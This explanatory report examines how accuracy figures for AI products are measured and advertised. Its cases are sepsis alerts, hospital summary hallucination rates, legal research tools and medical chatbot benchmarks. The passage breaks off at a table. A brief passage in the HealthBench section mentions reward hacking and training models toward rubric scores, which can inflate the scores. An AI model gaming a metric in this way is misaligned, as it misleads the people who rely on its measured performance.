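Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can train on its own patients. The largest evaluation of this version so far is *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), led by Andrew Wong, the first author of the 2021 paper. It covered 227,091 hospital visits and stays at four health systems. This time the model performed about as well as Epic had reported, or better. Epic had told the researchers in an online meeting that its own tests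 gave AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, and they found 0.82 to 0.92. The new model also outperformed the old one at every site, and its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only predictions made before the doctors' first orders.

The alerts were still mostly wrong. The researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUC | Patients with sepsis | Positive predictive value |
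|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 6.4% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 0.90 | 3.5% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 1.8% | 20% |

MetroHealth had the highest AUC, yet Oregon's alerts were right more often because sepsis was over three times as common there. A hospital that chose between products by AUC alone could easily expect the wrong thing. At Michigan about one alert in eight was right, as in 2021, although the new model caught nearly twice the share of cases. (The comparison is rough because the two studies defined sepsis differently.)

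Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30 percent of sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity there from 60 to about 42 percent ($0.6 \times 0.7$). The exclusion is defensible because no software has much time to warn anyone about a patient who is already that ill on arrival. But a hospital that wants to know how many of its sepsis patients will trigger a useful alert needs the lower number.

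An alert that is right one time in four, or one in eight, may be good enough, depending on what staff have to do in response. Kamran and colleagues mention an earlier suggestion to aim for 60 percent correct alerts. Wong, Currey and colleagues think alerts with the lower rates could be useful for adding patients to a watch list, where a wrong alert has little consequence.

### How one model can score 0.94 or 0.62

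Even the revised model's measured accuracy depends heavily on who designs the test. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran it silently on 198,494 visits and stays in the Mass General Brigham hospitals and scored the same predictions under several official definitions of sepsis (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). The AUC was 0.94 under the definition used for American hospitals' quality reports, 0.89 under Sepsis-3, which is common in research, and 0.85 under the one for public health surveillance. A company could advertise the 0.94 because it comes from an official definition.

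The choice of patients had an even larger effect. About two thirds of the visits were by people the emergency department sent home, and fewer than 0.3 percent of them had sepsis. Giving a person with a sprained ankle a lower score than someone with sepsis is fairly easy. Among patients the department admitted to hospital, the group doctors most need help with, the AUC under Sepsis-3 was only 0.75.

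A test can also count either patients or predictions. The usual method uses only each patient's highest score, taken from before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, from the whole stay. Staff, however, deal with a stream of alerts. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) applied both methods to 31,951 stays at Tufts Medicine, near Boston, in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Counting patients gave an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for each true one. Checking each hour's prediction against whether sepsis followed within eight hours gave an AUC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for each true one.

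The drop at Tufts may be unusually large because the hospitals used a version that Epic had not adapted to their patients. In Dutta and colleagues' study, a locally trained version scored 0.84 for predictions within eight hours. Still, scores fell in both places when the researchers counted predictions, as they did at the four health systems in Wong's study.

All of these tests measure how long before a formal time of onset an alert comes, but doctors may act sooner than that. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the onset time set by the Sepsis-3 definition. An alert four hours before onset would count as early in most tests, but it would come three hours after the average clinician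 in the survey would have started treatment.

### One severe hallucination in 100,000

Epic's AUC was a standard measure, but Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas, advertised a measure of its own. Its software drafts summaries of hospital patients' conditions and treatment for doctors and nurses to read. Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce plausible but false statements, and Pieces claimed a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000.

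In an August 2023 press release, Pieces Technologies (2023) had put the rate below 0.1 percent, or one in 1,000. The advertising that Texas later investigated gave a rate a hundred times lower. The percentages alone don't show whether the product improved that much or the company changed what it counted.

Doctors can disagree about whether an error is "severe". Stanford University (2026) described a trial of MedAgentBrief, an AI tool that drafts discharge summaries. One physician thought a draft was likely to cause moderate harm because it reported a switch to antibiotic tablets without explaining that the patient had already finished a nine-day course and was taking the tablets to prevent a different problem. Independent reviewers saw no risk. When a rate is as low as the one Pieces advertised, a few such disagreements would change the result.

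In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, one AI summary described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" when the notes had "moderate". That one-word error could push a doctor towards the wrong treatment.

The advertised severe error rate of "<1 per 100,000" has no unit, so it could be per summary or per statement. Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries by September 2024. One severe error per 100,000 summaries would mean about 54 errors in total. If a typical summary contained 20 statements, one per 100,000 statements would mean about 1,080. The 2023 press release gave a future target per summary, which suggests that Pieces counted in summaries.

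Such a low rate is also very hard to check. If reviewers read $n$ summaries and find no severe error, they can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about $3/n$. To support a claim of one in 100,000, they would have to read about 300,000 summaries and find no severe error. At five minutes each, that would take one doctor 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work.

A company could instead count the errors that users report or correct. That takes less work, but every error that nobody notices counts as a correct statement. In the 2023 release, a hospital's chief medical officer took the small share of edits by clinicians as a good sign. It might have been, or busy clinicians might not have compared the summaries with the notes. Pieces does not explain in the release how it counted.

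As a baseline, it cites studies that found serious factual errors in as many as 10 percent of patients' medical records. But a record may cover years of care, while a summary may cover only a few days, so a record has many more chances to contain an error. The studies also did not use Pieces' definition of "severe".

Finally, a hallucination rate might not count omissions, so a summariser could have a rate of zero and still leave out a patient's allergy. The draft that worried the physician contained nothing invented. Feedback on 100 summaries in the Stanford trial found omissions in 25 percent, inaccuracies in 20 percent and hallucinations in only 2 percent.

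### Texas, the FTC and accuracy claims

On 18 September 2024 Texas announced a settlement with Pieces under the state's law against deceptive trade practices. In the press release, the Texas Attorney General (2024) called the company's metrics "likely inaccurate" and said they may have deceived hospitals. At least four major Texas hospitals were using the product. The press release does not include an error rate calculated by the state.

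Pieces paid no penalty, although the law allows up to $10,000 per violation (Privacy World, *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims*, 2024). It also admitted nothing. The company told The HIPAA Journal, for *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and had reported its hallucination rate accurately. It objected that the agreement never mentions the safety of its products, and said it had graded hallucinations by severity because the industry had no common system for grading them in hospital summaries.

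It is reasonable to invent a metric when no standard exists, but not to advertise it without a clear definition. Neither side's public statements included the underlying counts, so readers can't judge from them whether the rate was accurate.

For five years, the settlement requires Pieces to explain what any advertised metric means and how the company calculates it, and to tell customers about known risks and limitations. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* describes an alternative under which the company can instead have an independent auditor assess the product. Texas didn't set a maximum error rate.

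In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, acted against Workado, which sold a detector for AI-written text. Workado claimed the detector was 98 percent accurate, but the FTC cited independent testing that found 53 percent accuracy on general-purpose text. Workado had advertised a score from one kind of text as if it applied to all kinds. According to the complaint, as described in the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), the model behind the detector could classify only academic writing well, while Workado's customers submitted marketing copy.

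An FTC official compared the detector to a coin toss, which may be too harsh or too kind, depending on how often the detector flags human writing. The FTC's analysis describes the 53 percent as the share of AI-written, non-academic text that the model classified correctly, so it doesn't measure those false alarms. A detector with that 53 percent rate would be much better than a coin toss if it never flagged human writing, but about as bad as one if it flagged half of it, and those errors could do real harm to a student or a freelance writer.

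The FTC approved the final order against Workado on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. Workado may not make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" at the time. The proposed terms also required Workado to describe that evidence on its website. It is still unsettled what kind of evidence is sufficient, but Crowell & Moring expects in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) that companies will have to show how they trained and tested the model.

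These cases suggest that consumer-protection law works best against a specific number with little evidence to support it. It would be less effective against a figure like Epic's first AUC, which even a critic accepted as correct under Epic's definition. Texas's requirement that Pieces disclose its definition and method would be more useful there, because a hospital that knew about the billing codes could have asked for a different test. A company can also comply with either settlement by advertising no figures, which would prevent deception but leave buyers with even less information.

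### Signs of trust and distrust among clinicians

There is little direct evidence of how these episodes affected clinicians' trust. Researchers who studied the sepsis model often warn of alert fatigue, in which staff stop paying attention because so many alerts are false. They infer this risk from the number of false alerts, and none of the evaluations above reports how often doctors ignored alerts. At Tufts and Mass General Brigham, the model ran silently, so doctors never saw its scores.

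Hospitals were slow to give up the first version. In May 2025, almost four years after the critical study, Epic told Dutta and colleagues that 125 healthcare organisations were using the first version and 78 the second. By August, more than 100 still had the first version, while 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals in total, had the second. The University of Michigan used the first version for alerts until it switched in November 2024, although its own researchers had measured the model's AUC at 0.63 and later, for predictions made before treatment, at 0.47.

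Hospitals' continued use of a tool built into their records software is weak evidence that they trust it. A replacement may take months to set up, and managers may think a poor warning is better than none. Mass General Brigham's decision to test the new model on its own patients before considering clinical use suggests caution about the developer's figures, though a careful hospital might do the same with any product.

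There is even less evidence about Pieces. Two health systems, Children's Health and OSF HealthCare, took part in a $25 million investment in the company about a week before Texas announced the settlement, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The investment suggests confidence, but it also gave them an interest in the product's success. Neither Fierce Healthcare nor The HIPAA Journal reported whether any hospital later dropped the software, or what the doctors who used it thought.

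Ten physicians in the study of AI chart summaries gave feedback in 147 written comments. Most of it was positive, even though they often reported inaccuracies, and they complained more about missing or confusing information than about hallucinations. They were judging summaries of their own patients' charts, where they could spot mistakes, and the study did not involve an advertised error rate. Their comments are evidence that doctors can find an imperfect tool useful, but comments from ten volunteers can't show whether a misleading figure from the tool's maker would have changed their minds.

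## Legal research tools and the claim of no invented citations

Lawyers can check an AI system's work more easily than doctors can count the patients a sepsis alert missed, because a legal answer usually names the cases it rests on, but some lawyers don't look them up. In 2023 a New York lawyer faced sanctions for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. Later that year LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two companies that dominate American legal research, began selling AI tools. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", a stronger claim than the tiny rate of severe hallucinations that Pieces advertised for hospital notes. An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the Westlaw database, said its method reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

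### Search first, then write

Both companies use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A language model on its own answers from patterns it learned in training, so it can give a plausible but wrong name or date when asked about an obscure case. A RAG system searches a database first. It typically turns the question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds passages with similar numbers, and gives them to the language model along with the question. The model can then draw on real legal texts when it writes its answer.

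Search tools help a great deal. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 general-purpose models on 413 research questions written by practising attorneys, once with search tools and once without. The strongest model, Claude Opus 4.8, got 42.9 percent of the questions completely right with the tools and 8.7 percent without.

The model invents fewer cases because it can copy real names from the passages, but each step can still go wrong. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) found this when they tested both companies' tools at Stanford University for *Hallucination-Free?*. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", a rule about mistakes of fact in criminal cases, LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term with similar wording. A search can also return a case that a later court has overruled. Lexis+ AI once presented a rule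 as good law and supported it by citing the case that had overturned it.

A model can misread a passage even when it has the right one. Westlaw's tool stated the opposite of what the Supreme Court had held in *Robers v. United States*, and in another answer it credited a court with a policy that the defendant had announced. The researchers thought reasoning errors contributed to 61 percent of the Westlaw tool's hallucinations, compared with 28 percent for Lexis+ AI. The most common cause of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations was poor retrieval.

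### What counts as a hallucination

Before the main test, someone asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. It wrongly answered with a real case by a different judge, probably because one of the parties was named William Luther.

Magesh and colleagues call an answer hallucinated if it contains a false statement or cites a source that doesn't support its claims. They count refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete.

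| Answer | Label in the Stanford study | Invented case? |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right | Accurate | No |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning | Hallucinated | No |
| Yes, with no citation | Incomplete | No |
| No | Hallucinated | No |

A company that counts only invented cases could report a hallucination rate of zero for all four answers. LexisNexis's claim was close to this. Its product chief, Jeffrey Pfeifer, told LawNext (2024), a legal technology news site, that "linked" meant users could click through to the source, and that a missing link warned them that the software couldn't validate the citation. He said the Stanford team had taken a "wider position" on what a hallucination is. (Even the narrow claim is in some doubt, since Magesh and colleagues mention a report from 2024 of Lexis+ AI citing cases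 decided in 2025.)

Thomson Reuters did not define "hallucination" consistently. One executive seemed to mean only made-up cases and statutes, while another spoke of answers that sound plausible but are completely false. In August 2024 Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, proposed dropping the word. He wrote in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (2024) that customers would worry at least as much about a real case that is wrong for the question as about a fabricated one, and that "errors" described the problem better.

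That seems right, and it makes the original advertising hard to defend. A lawyer who looks up an invented case finds out immediately that it doesn't exist. But if the case is real, the lawyer has to read it to discover that it doesn't support the statement, and may also need to know whether it still applies in that court. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes testing whether the authority cited for each claim supports it in the relevant jurisdiction, on the relevant date and at that stage of the case.

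### The Stanford test

The team put together 202 questions and registered them publicly in March 2024, before running the test, so that nobody could suspect the researchers of picking questions the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation. Seventy had answers that depended on the place or date, 30 asked for simple facts, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers pasted each question into the products by hand and graded the answers themselves. A fourth person independently graded a sample of 48 answers and agreed with the researchers' labels 85 percent of the time.

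| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 45% |

With 202 questions, the margin of error is about five points either way for Lexis+ AI's 17 percent and six or seven for Westlaw's 33 percent, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Length explains part of it, because the Westlaw tool's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219, and a single false statement was enough to mark an answer as hallucinated. If every word carried the same independent risk, answers 1.6 times as long would raise Lexis+ AI's rate in the last column from 21 to about 31 percent ($1 - 0.79^{1.6}$), well short of Westlaw's 44.

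All the tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 without a database, so the companies were right that their method helps. The researchers deliberately chose difficult questions to test whether RAG had solved the problem as advertised, so the 17 and 33 percent rates don't estimate how often a working lawyer would get a bad answer. Both rates equally undermine the companies' claim to have solved the problem.

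### The wrong Thomson Reuters product

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, left out Westlaw's tool and compared Lexis+ AI with Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only Thomson Reuters's own guides and articles about legal practice. Thomson Reuters objected that this product wasn't meant for researching cases and statutes and "would understandably not perform well". LawNext added that the "nearly zero" remark, which the researchers had quoted against Thomson Reuters, referred to the Westlaw tool they hadn't tested.

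These were fair criticisms, but Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. It granted access after the first results came out, and the team ran the same questions on the tool between 23 and 27 May. The Westlaw tool gave accurate answers about twice as often as the product tested first, but it also hallucinated nearly twice as often, largely because it refused to answer less often.

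LexisNexis told Artificial Lawyer (*Stanford GenAI Study Debacle*, 2024) that its own data suggested a much lower rate of hallucination. It also advertised the Stanford study on its website as evidence that Lexis+ AI significantly outperformed its rival's product, Ask Practical Law AI.

Thomson Reuters responded to the retest by saying that its own testing, based on hundreds of real research questions, had found the Westlaw tool to be about 90 percent accurate. Two lawyers graded the answers, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the Stanford team had used types of question that customers rarely or never ask.

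He may be partly right, since only the company knows what customers ask. But the tools also hallucinated often on general research questions, including those from bar exam preparation, so a few unusual categories can't account for the whole difference. It's also unclear which Stanford figure to compare with Thomson Reuters's 10 percent. The comparable figure is 58 percent if the company counted incomplete answers as inaccurate, and closer to 33 percent if it left them out. The company's reply didn't include the questions or grading rules that would settle this.

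### The tools in 2026

Neither of the main products in the Stanford test is still its maker's flagship. At LexisNexis, Lexis+ with Protégé replaced Lexis+ AI in February 2026 (LawNext, 2026), and Thomson Reuters now promotes CoCounsel Legal, which draws on both Westlaw and Practical Law. The advertising has changed too. Thomson Reuters promises that every output is "traceable to verifiable sources", and LexisNexis advertises citations linked to "real, verifiable sources". These promises are easier to keep than the old one, but they too are more about whether a source exists than whether it supports the answer.

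Both companies also sell AI surveys of the law in all 50 states. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) quotes Westlaw's promise of "comprehensive reports" that save hours or even days. If a survey leaves out one state's statute, every citation in it can still be real and correctly described, so a hallucination rate wouldn't show the omission.

Independent error rates for the new products are hard to find. Two papers from October 2026, one by Drozdov and colleagues and the other titled *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), still cite the range of 17 to 33 percent from the 2024 test when they discuss commercial tools. Court records show that problems continue, though not how often. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel. In October, another federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted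 taking statements from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them.

General-purpose models offer an indirect comparison. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 42.9 percent in Drozdov and colleagues' test when an answer counted only if it met every requirement and all its web links led to the authority it claimed. With partial credit, it scored 85.4 percent. But across all 13 models, 29.5 percent of answers lacked at least one of the most important elements. Average scores were 44 percent in health law and 15 percent in family law. All 13 models came out between February and June 2026, and newer ones may do better. A specialised product built on such a model could also do better, or it could retrieve the wrong documents. The benchmark doesn't include a specialised product from LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters.

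### A test that vendors can leave

Vals AI, the company behind *Legal Research Bench*, had tried to test commercial products directly. For the first Vals Legal AI Report, in February 2025, it compared four products with a control group of lawyers on realistic tasks supplied by large American law firms. The products were Thomson Reuters's CoCounsel, Harvey, vLex's Vincent AI and Vecflow's Oliver. The report covered seven skills, such as summarising documents, but left legal research for a later report.

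Vendors had to agree to take part, and they could withdraw from any single task or from the whole study, according to Legaltech Hub's *Vals AI Releases Benchmarking Report Assessing Capabilities of Top Legal GenAI Platforms*. LexisNexis withdrew. It told Artificial Lawyer that a product upgrade had made the analysis "out-of-date and inaccurate" (*Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study*, 2025). It had made a similar point about the Stanford test. Vendors update these products constantly, so they could raise the same objection to almost any test.

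Some companies complained that they had never heard of the first study, so Vals issued an open call for the next one. It tested Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT on 200 questions about US law and published the results in October 2025. Both the specialised tools and ChatGPT were more accurate than the lawyers. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis had not opted in and gave no reason (LawNext, 2025). vLex had agreed to take part but withdrew before publication, saying the benchmark wasn't designed for enterprise tools. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took the test and then didn't want its results made public.

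A right to withdraw has much the same effect as the private testing on Chatbot Arena. If every product that scored below the lawyers dropped out, readers would see a table in which all the software beat the lawyers. Outsiders can't tell whether that happened here. The published scores can still help a firm choose between the remaining products, but they are poor evidence about legal AI in general, and they don't cover the products most American lawyers would recognise.

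Vals's organisers had little choice, because they might not have been able to produce the report without the vendors' consent. Academic researchers face the same obstacle, since many legal products are available only to law firms, and LexisNexis's terms of use forbid automated queries.

### Who could run a public test

In July 2026 Guha, Zhang and colleagues, in *There is no free benchmark*, called for public benchmarking of legal AI and described the field as illegible, meaning that the public has little information about how well commonly used products perform. (The co-authors include Christopher Manning and Daniel Ho from the Stanford study. Guha has consulted for Casetext, a company that Thomson Reuters bought.)

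The paper gives an example of what happens without a common test. The company Paxton AI announced more than 94 percent accuracy on what it called the "Stanford Hallucination Benchmark". The task was to recognise whether one case had explicitly overruled another, which a program that only counts words can do almost perfectly.

Guha and colleagues mainly argue that every candidate for running a better test lacks something. Vendors have the money and expertise but want to sell their products. Law firms know how lawyers use the tools, but a firm that finds the best one has a reason to keep quiet about it. Academics are short of money and access, and governments are short of technical staff. Testing legal tools is also expensive, because lawyers have to grade the answers, and the correct answer to a question about eviction can change from one county to the next.

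They therefore suggest different arrangements for different budgets. A well-funded independent body could copy NIST's face recognition tests, in which vendors submit their systems to be evaluated on private data. If there is less money, a consortium of vendors, law firms, academics and public bodies could divide the work. If there is very little, funders could pay for narrow tests of the chatbots that people without lawyers consult about matters such as bankruptcy or child custody.

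"Public" in this plan applies mainly to the results, because developers could train on the questions if those were public too. Vals keeps most of its research questions secret for that reason, and *JudgmentBench* (2026) lists Harvey, Thomson Reuters and Vals among the makers of legal benchmarks that are not fully open. Secrecy is easier to justify for Vals, which doesn't sell the products it tests, than for the other two. Thomson Reuters has called for third-party evaluation and offered in 2024 to form a consortium with the Stanford team, though it also wanted industry to help set the benchmarks and definitions.

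### Distrust of vendors and fear of judges

Greg Lambert, who runs knowledge services at the law firm Jackson Walker, had criticised the Stanford team for testing the wrong product. He still concluded that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis had "over-promised" and could no longer excuse errors by saying that the tools would improve. His is only one opinion, but it shows distrust of the vendors' claims from a customer with no obvious wish to defend the study.

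Dahn describes a different attitude. Before the launch, Thomson Reuters asked attorneys whether they wanted a tool that sometimes made mistakes, and most said they wanted it immediately. They also said they would never trust an answer they knew came from AI and would check the original sources. By August 2024 customers had submitted more than 1.5 million questions. These lawyers intended to rely on the tool to find cases without trusting what it wrote. This account comes from the company that sells the tool, which has an interest in showing that customers check its answers.

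Checking catches some errors but not others. Dahn argues that reading the cited cases exposes most mistakes and that lawyers have to read them anyway, but he accepts that it won't always reveal an answer that is entirely wrong. Magesh and colleagues found that the Westlaw tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing that case, which left the lawyer nothing to look up. They also warn that checking every statement uses up the time the tool was supposed to save.

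Lawyers have a reason to check AI output whatever they think of LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters. The American Bar Association tells them to verify it, and courts punish those who don't. According to *Commit or Abstain?*, a public tracker has counted 2,203 court matters with hallucinated material, more than half of them (1,264) from 2026. An updated version of *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reports that the count was 1,345 in April 2026 and included 509 attorneys and 803 people representing themselves. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* attributes most of the reported incidents to consumer chatbots rather than commercial research platforms, so the sanctions are a poor guide to the platforms' reliability.

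A lawyer who distrusts a vendor might switch to a competitor or ask to see its test results, but one who fears a judge has to check the citations whichever company made the software. LawNext wrote in February 2026 that many legal professionals were still reluctant to use generative AI because it hallucinates, which fits either motive. A survey could distinguish the two motives by asking the same lawyers about both before and after they saw the Stanford results.

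## Health chatbots and diagnostic systems tested by their makers

Nobody requires patients to check the advice a chatbot gives them, and most lack the training to do so. More than 40 million people a day consult ChatGPT about their health, according to an OpenAI figure reported in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026). OpenAI also created one of the best-known tests of chatbots' health advice.

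### How HealthBench turns an answer into a score

OpenAI released the test, HealthBench, in May 2025. It worked on the benchmark with 262 physicians practising in 60 countries, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). HealthBench contains 5,000 realistic conversations, each ending with a message that the tested model has to answer. For each conversation, physicians wrote a rubric listing what a good answer should do and which mistakes it should avoid. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria in total, according to TechRound, or about ten per conversation. Each criterion is worth up to 10 points or carries a penalty. GPT-4.1, one of OpenAI's own models, marks which criteria each answer meets.

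*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper on models trained with rubrics, gives the formula:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points for all criteria met, minus penalties}}{\text{all the positive points available}}.$$

Suppose someone writes that their father has had a crushing pain in his chest for 20 minutes, and the rubric has three positive criteria and one negative one. (The example is invented.)

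| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call an ambulance now | +10 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Explains that this could be a heart attack | +6 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Asks about other symptoms | +4 | No | Yes | No |
| Suggests waiting to see if the pain passes | −8 | No | No | Yes |
| Score | | 10/20 = 50% | 10/20 = 50% | 8/20 = 40% |

Answer B is informative but leaves out the one thing that matters, yet it gets the same score as Answer A, which is blunt but could save the father's life. *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese medical benchmark from 2026, calls this kind of scoring compensatory, because points for one criterion can make up for missing another. Its makers chose a threshold that an answer has to reach.

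The scoring formula is also a choice. The researchers who studied rubric training rescored HealthBench answers so that avoiding a mistake earned points. Every score went up, because models avoid most of the listed mistakes. In the example, answers A and B would rise to 64 percent (18 of 28) and answer C to 57 percent.

Physicians supply knowledge that many benchmark makers lack, such as which omissions are dangerous and which are harmless. But OpenAI still decided which conversations to include, how to combine the points, which model would do the grading and which results to publish. It also defined two smaller versions of the test. HealthBench Consensus keeps only 34 important criteria that several physicians had validated, and HealthBench Hard keeps conversations that the leading models handled badly, as *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) explains.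 OpenAI published these results in 2025:

| Model | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 0.0% | 88.7% |
| o3 | 59.8% | 31.6% | 92.8% |

OpenAI deserves credit for printing all three scores side by side, which is more than a reader of most launch announcements gets.

Researchers have also started to train models on rubrics like these, and they report large gains on HealthBench. This may be a good way to teach a model medicine, but training toward a score can make it a less reliable measure of ability, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

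### Doctors score 43.7 on the successor

In April 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free tool for medical work, together with a new benchmark on which it beat human doctors (Becker's, *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*). The benchmark, *HealthBench Professional*, covers consultations, documentation and medical research. Physicians wrote the conversations with the new product, and at least three of them worked on the rubrics. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), the benchmark has 525 cases and adjusts scores for length because long answers can score higher in automated grading.

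The Decoder reproduced OpenAI's chart, which included these scores:

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Answers written by physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

The physicians had unlimited time and access to the web, so this is a fairer baseline than many. A rubric written and revised by several doctors probably contains more points than any one doctor would put in a reply to a colleague, and leaving some out may do no harm. The physicians' score of 43.7 therefore doesn't mean they answered badly more than half the time.

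The chart compares OpenAI's finished product with rivals' general models, which it beats by 12 points or more. About 11 points of that lead come from the difference between the product and OpenAI's bare model, GPT-5.4, which leads Claude by 1.1. However, OpenAI chose the cases partly because they were difficult for its own current models, which should lower its scores more than its rivals'.

By July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 60.5. LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, warns that this score isn't comparable with Anthropic's published HealthBench scores, so a hospital may be unable to choose between two developers' models even when both report results on the same test. In June OpenAI had said that GPT-5.5 Instant, the model behind free ChatGPT, performed about as well as its frontier models on the company's own health evaluations (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Brings Improved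 Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*). The latest healthcare launch followed on 16 November. The headline of Pennic's report, *HLTH26* (2026), mentions "99% Clinical Safety Benchmarks", but as with Pieces' hallucination rate, a buyer needs to know what the 99 percent measures.

### Microsoft's 85.5 percent and the doctors' 20

Microsoft tested whether AI could diagnose a patient from scratch. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a kind of game. The player sees two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to name a disease. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and gives only the information the player requests. If the file doesn't contain a test result, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible one, because answering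 "not available" would hint that the player was on the wrong track. Another model grades the final diagnosis from one to five, and a score of four or more counts as correct.

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, makes a single language model act as a panel of five doctors. One keeps a list of the three most likely diseases, one argues against the leading diagnosis, and one objects to expensive tests. For comparison, Microsoft recruited 21 physicians from the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience.

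| Player | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of visits and tests per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| OpenAI's o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, cheaper setting | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, most accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The physicians saw only the 56 newest cases, while the AI figures cover all 304. This difference doesn't favor the AI, which tended to do slightly better on the 56. Microsoft had also withheld those cases from its developers until the design was final, and most of them appeared after the models' training data ended, so memorization can't explain the result.

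The study's human baseline is problematic. Microsoft told the physicians not to use search engines, chatbots or any other online source of medical information, because the cases are on the internet and a doctor who searched for the symptoms might find the published answer. That justifies blocking the journal, but a doctor with a puzzling patient would normally look things up, ask a colleague or refer the patient to a specialist. Nori and colleagues concede all of this in their discussion of the study's limits. All 21 physicians were generalists, and the researchers also ask whether AI should be compared with a single doctor or a whole hospital team.

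Nobody knows how much better the doctors would have done with help. Microsoft could have found out by giving some of them an offline medical library with these cases removed, or by adding a few specialists. The doctors' 20 percent score is a sound estimate of how often a generalist working alone, from memory and in about 12 minutes, solves cases that a journal picked for their difficulty, but it is little guide to how often patients get the right diagnosis.

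Using doctors as the baseline also hides how much Microsoft's system adds. The o3 model alone accounts for about nine tenths of the gap between the doctors and the best MAI-DxO score. Microsoft's panel added about seven percentage points of accuracy or, in its cheaper setting, matched o3's accuracy closely for less than a third of the cost. Accuracy "four times higher" than doctors' makes a better headline, but the saving is more interesting for a hospital that already has access to a good model.

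None of the 304 cases involved a healthy patient, so the benchmark couldn't measure how often MAI-DxO suspects disease in people who don't have it. A system that suspected a rare tumour in everyone with a headache would cause a great deal of needless testing.

### The Oxford trial

The Gatekeeper gives accurate answers in clinical language, which real patients often don't. A randomised trial led by Andrew Bean at the University of Oxford tested how much that matters. According to the publisher's release on Scimex, *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, 1,298 people in Britain took part. They read medical scenarios written by doctors and had to say what might be wrong and what to do next. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while those in a control group used whatever they liked, such as a search engine.

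| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose a correct course of action |
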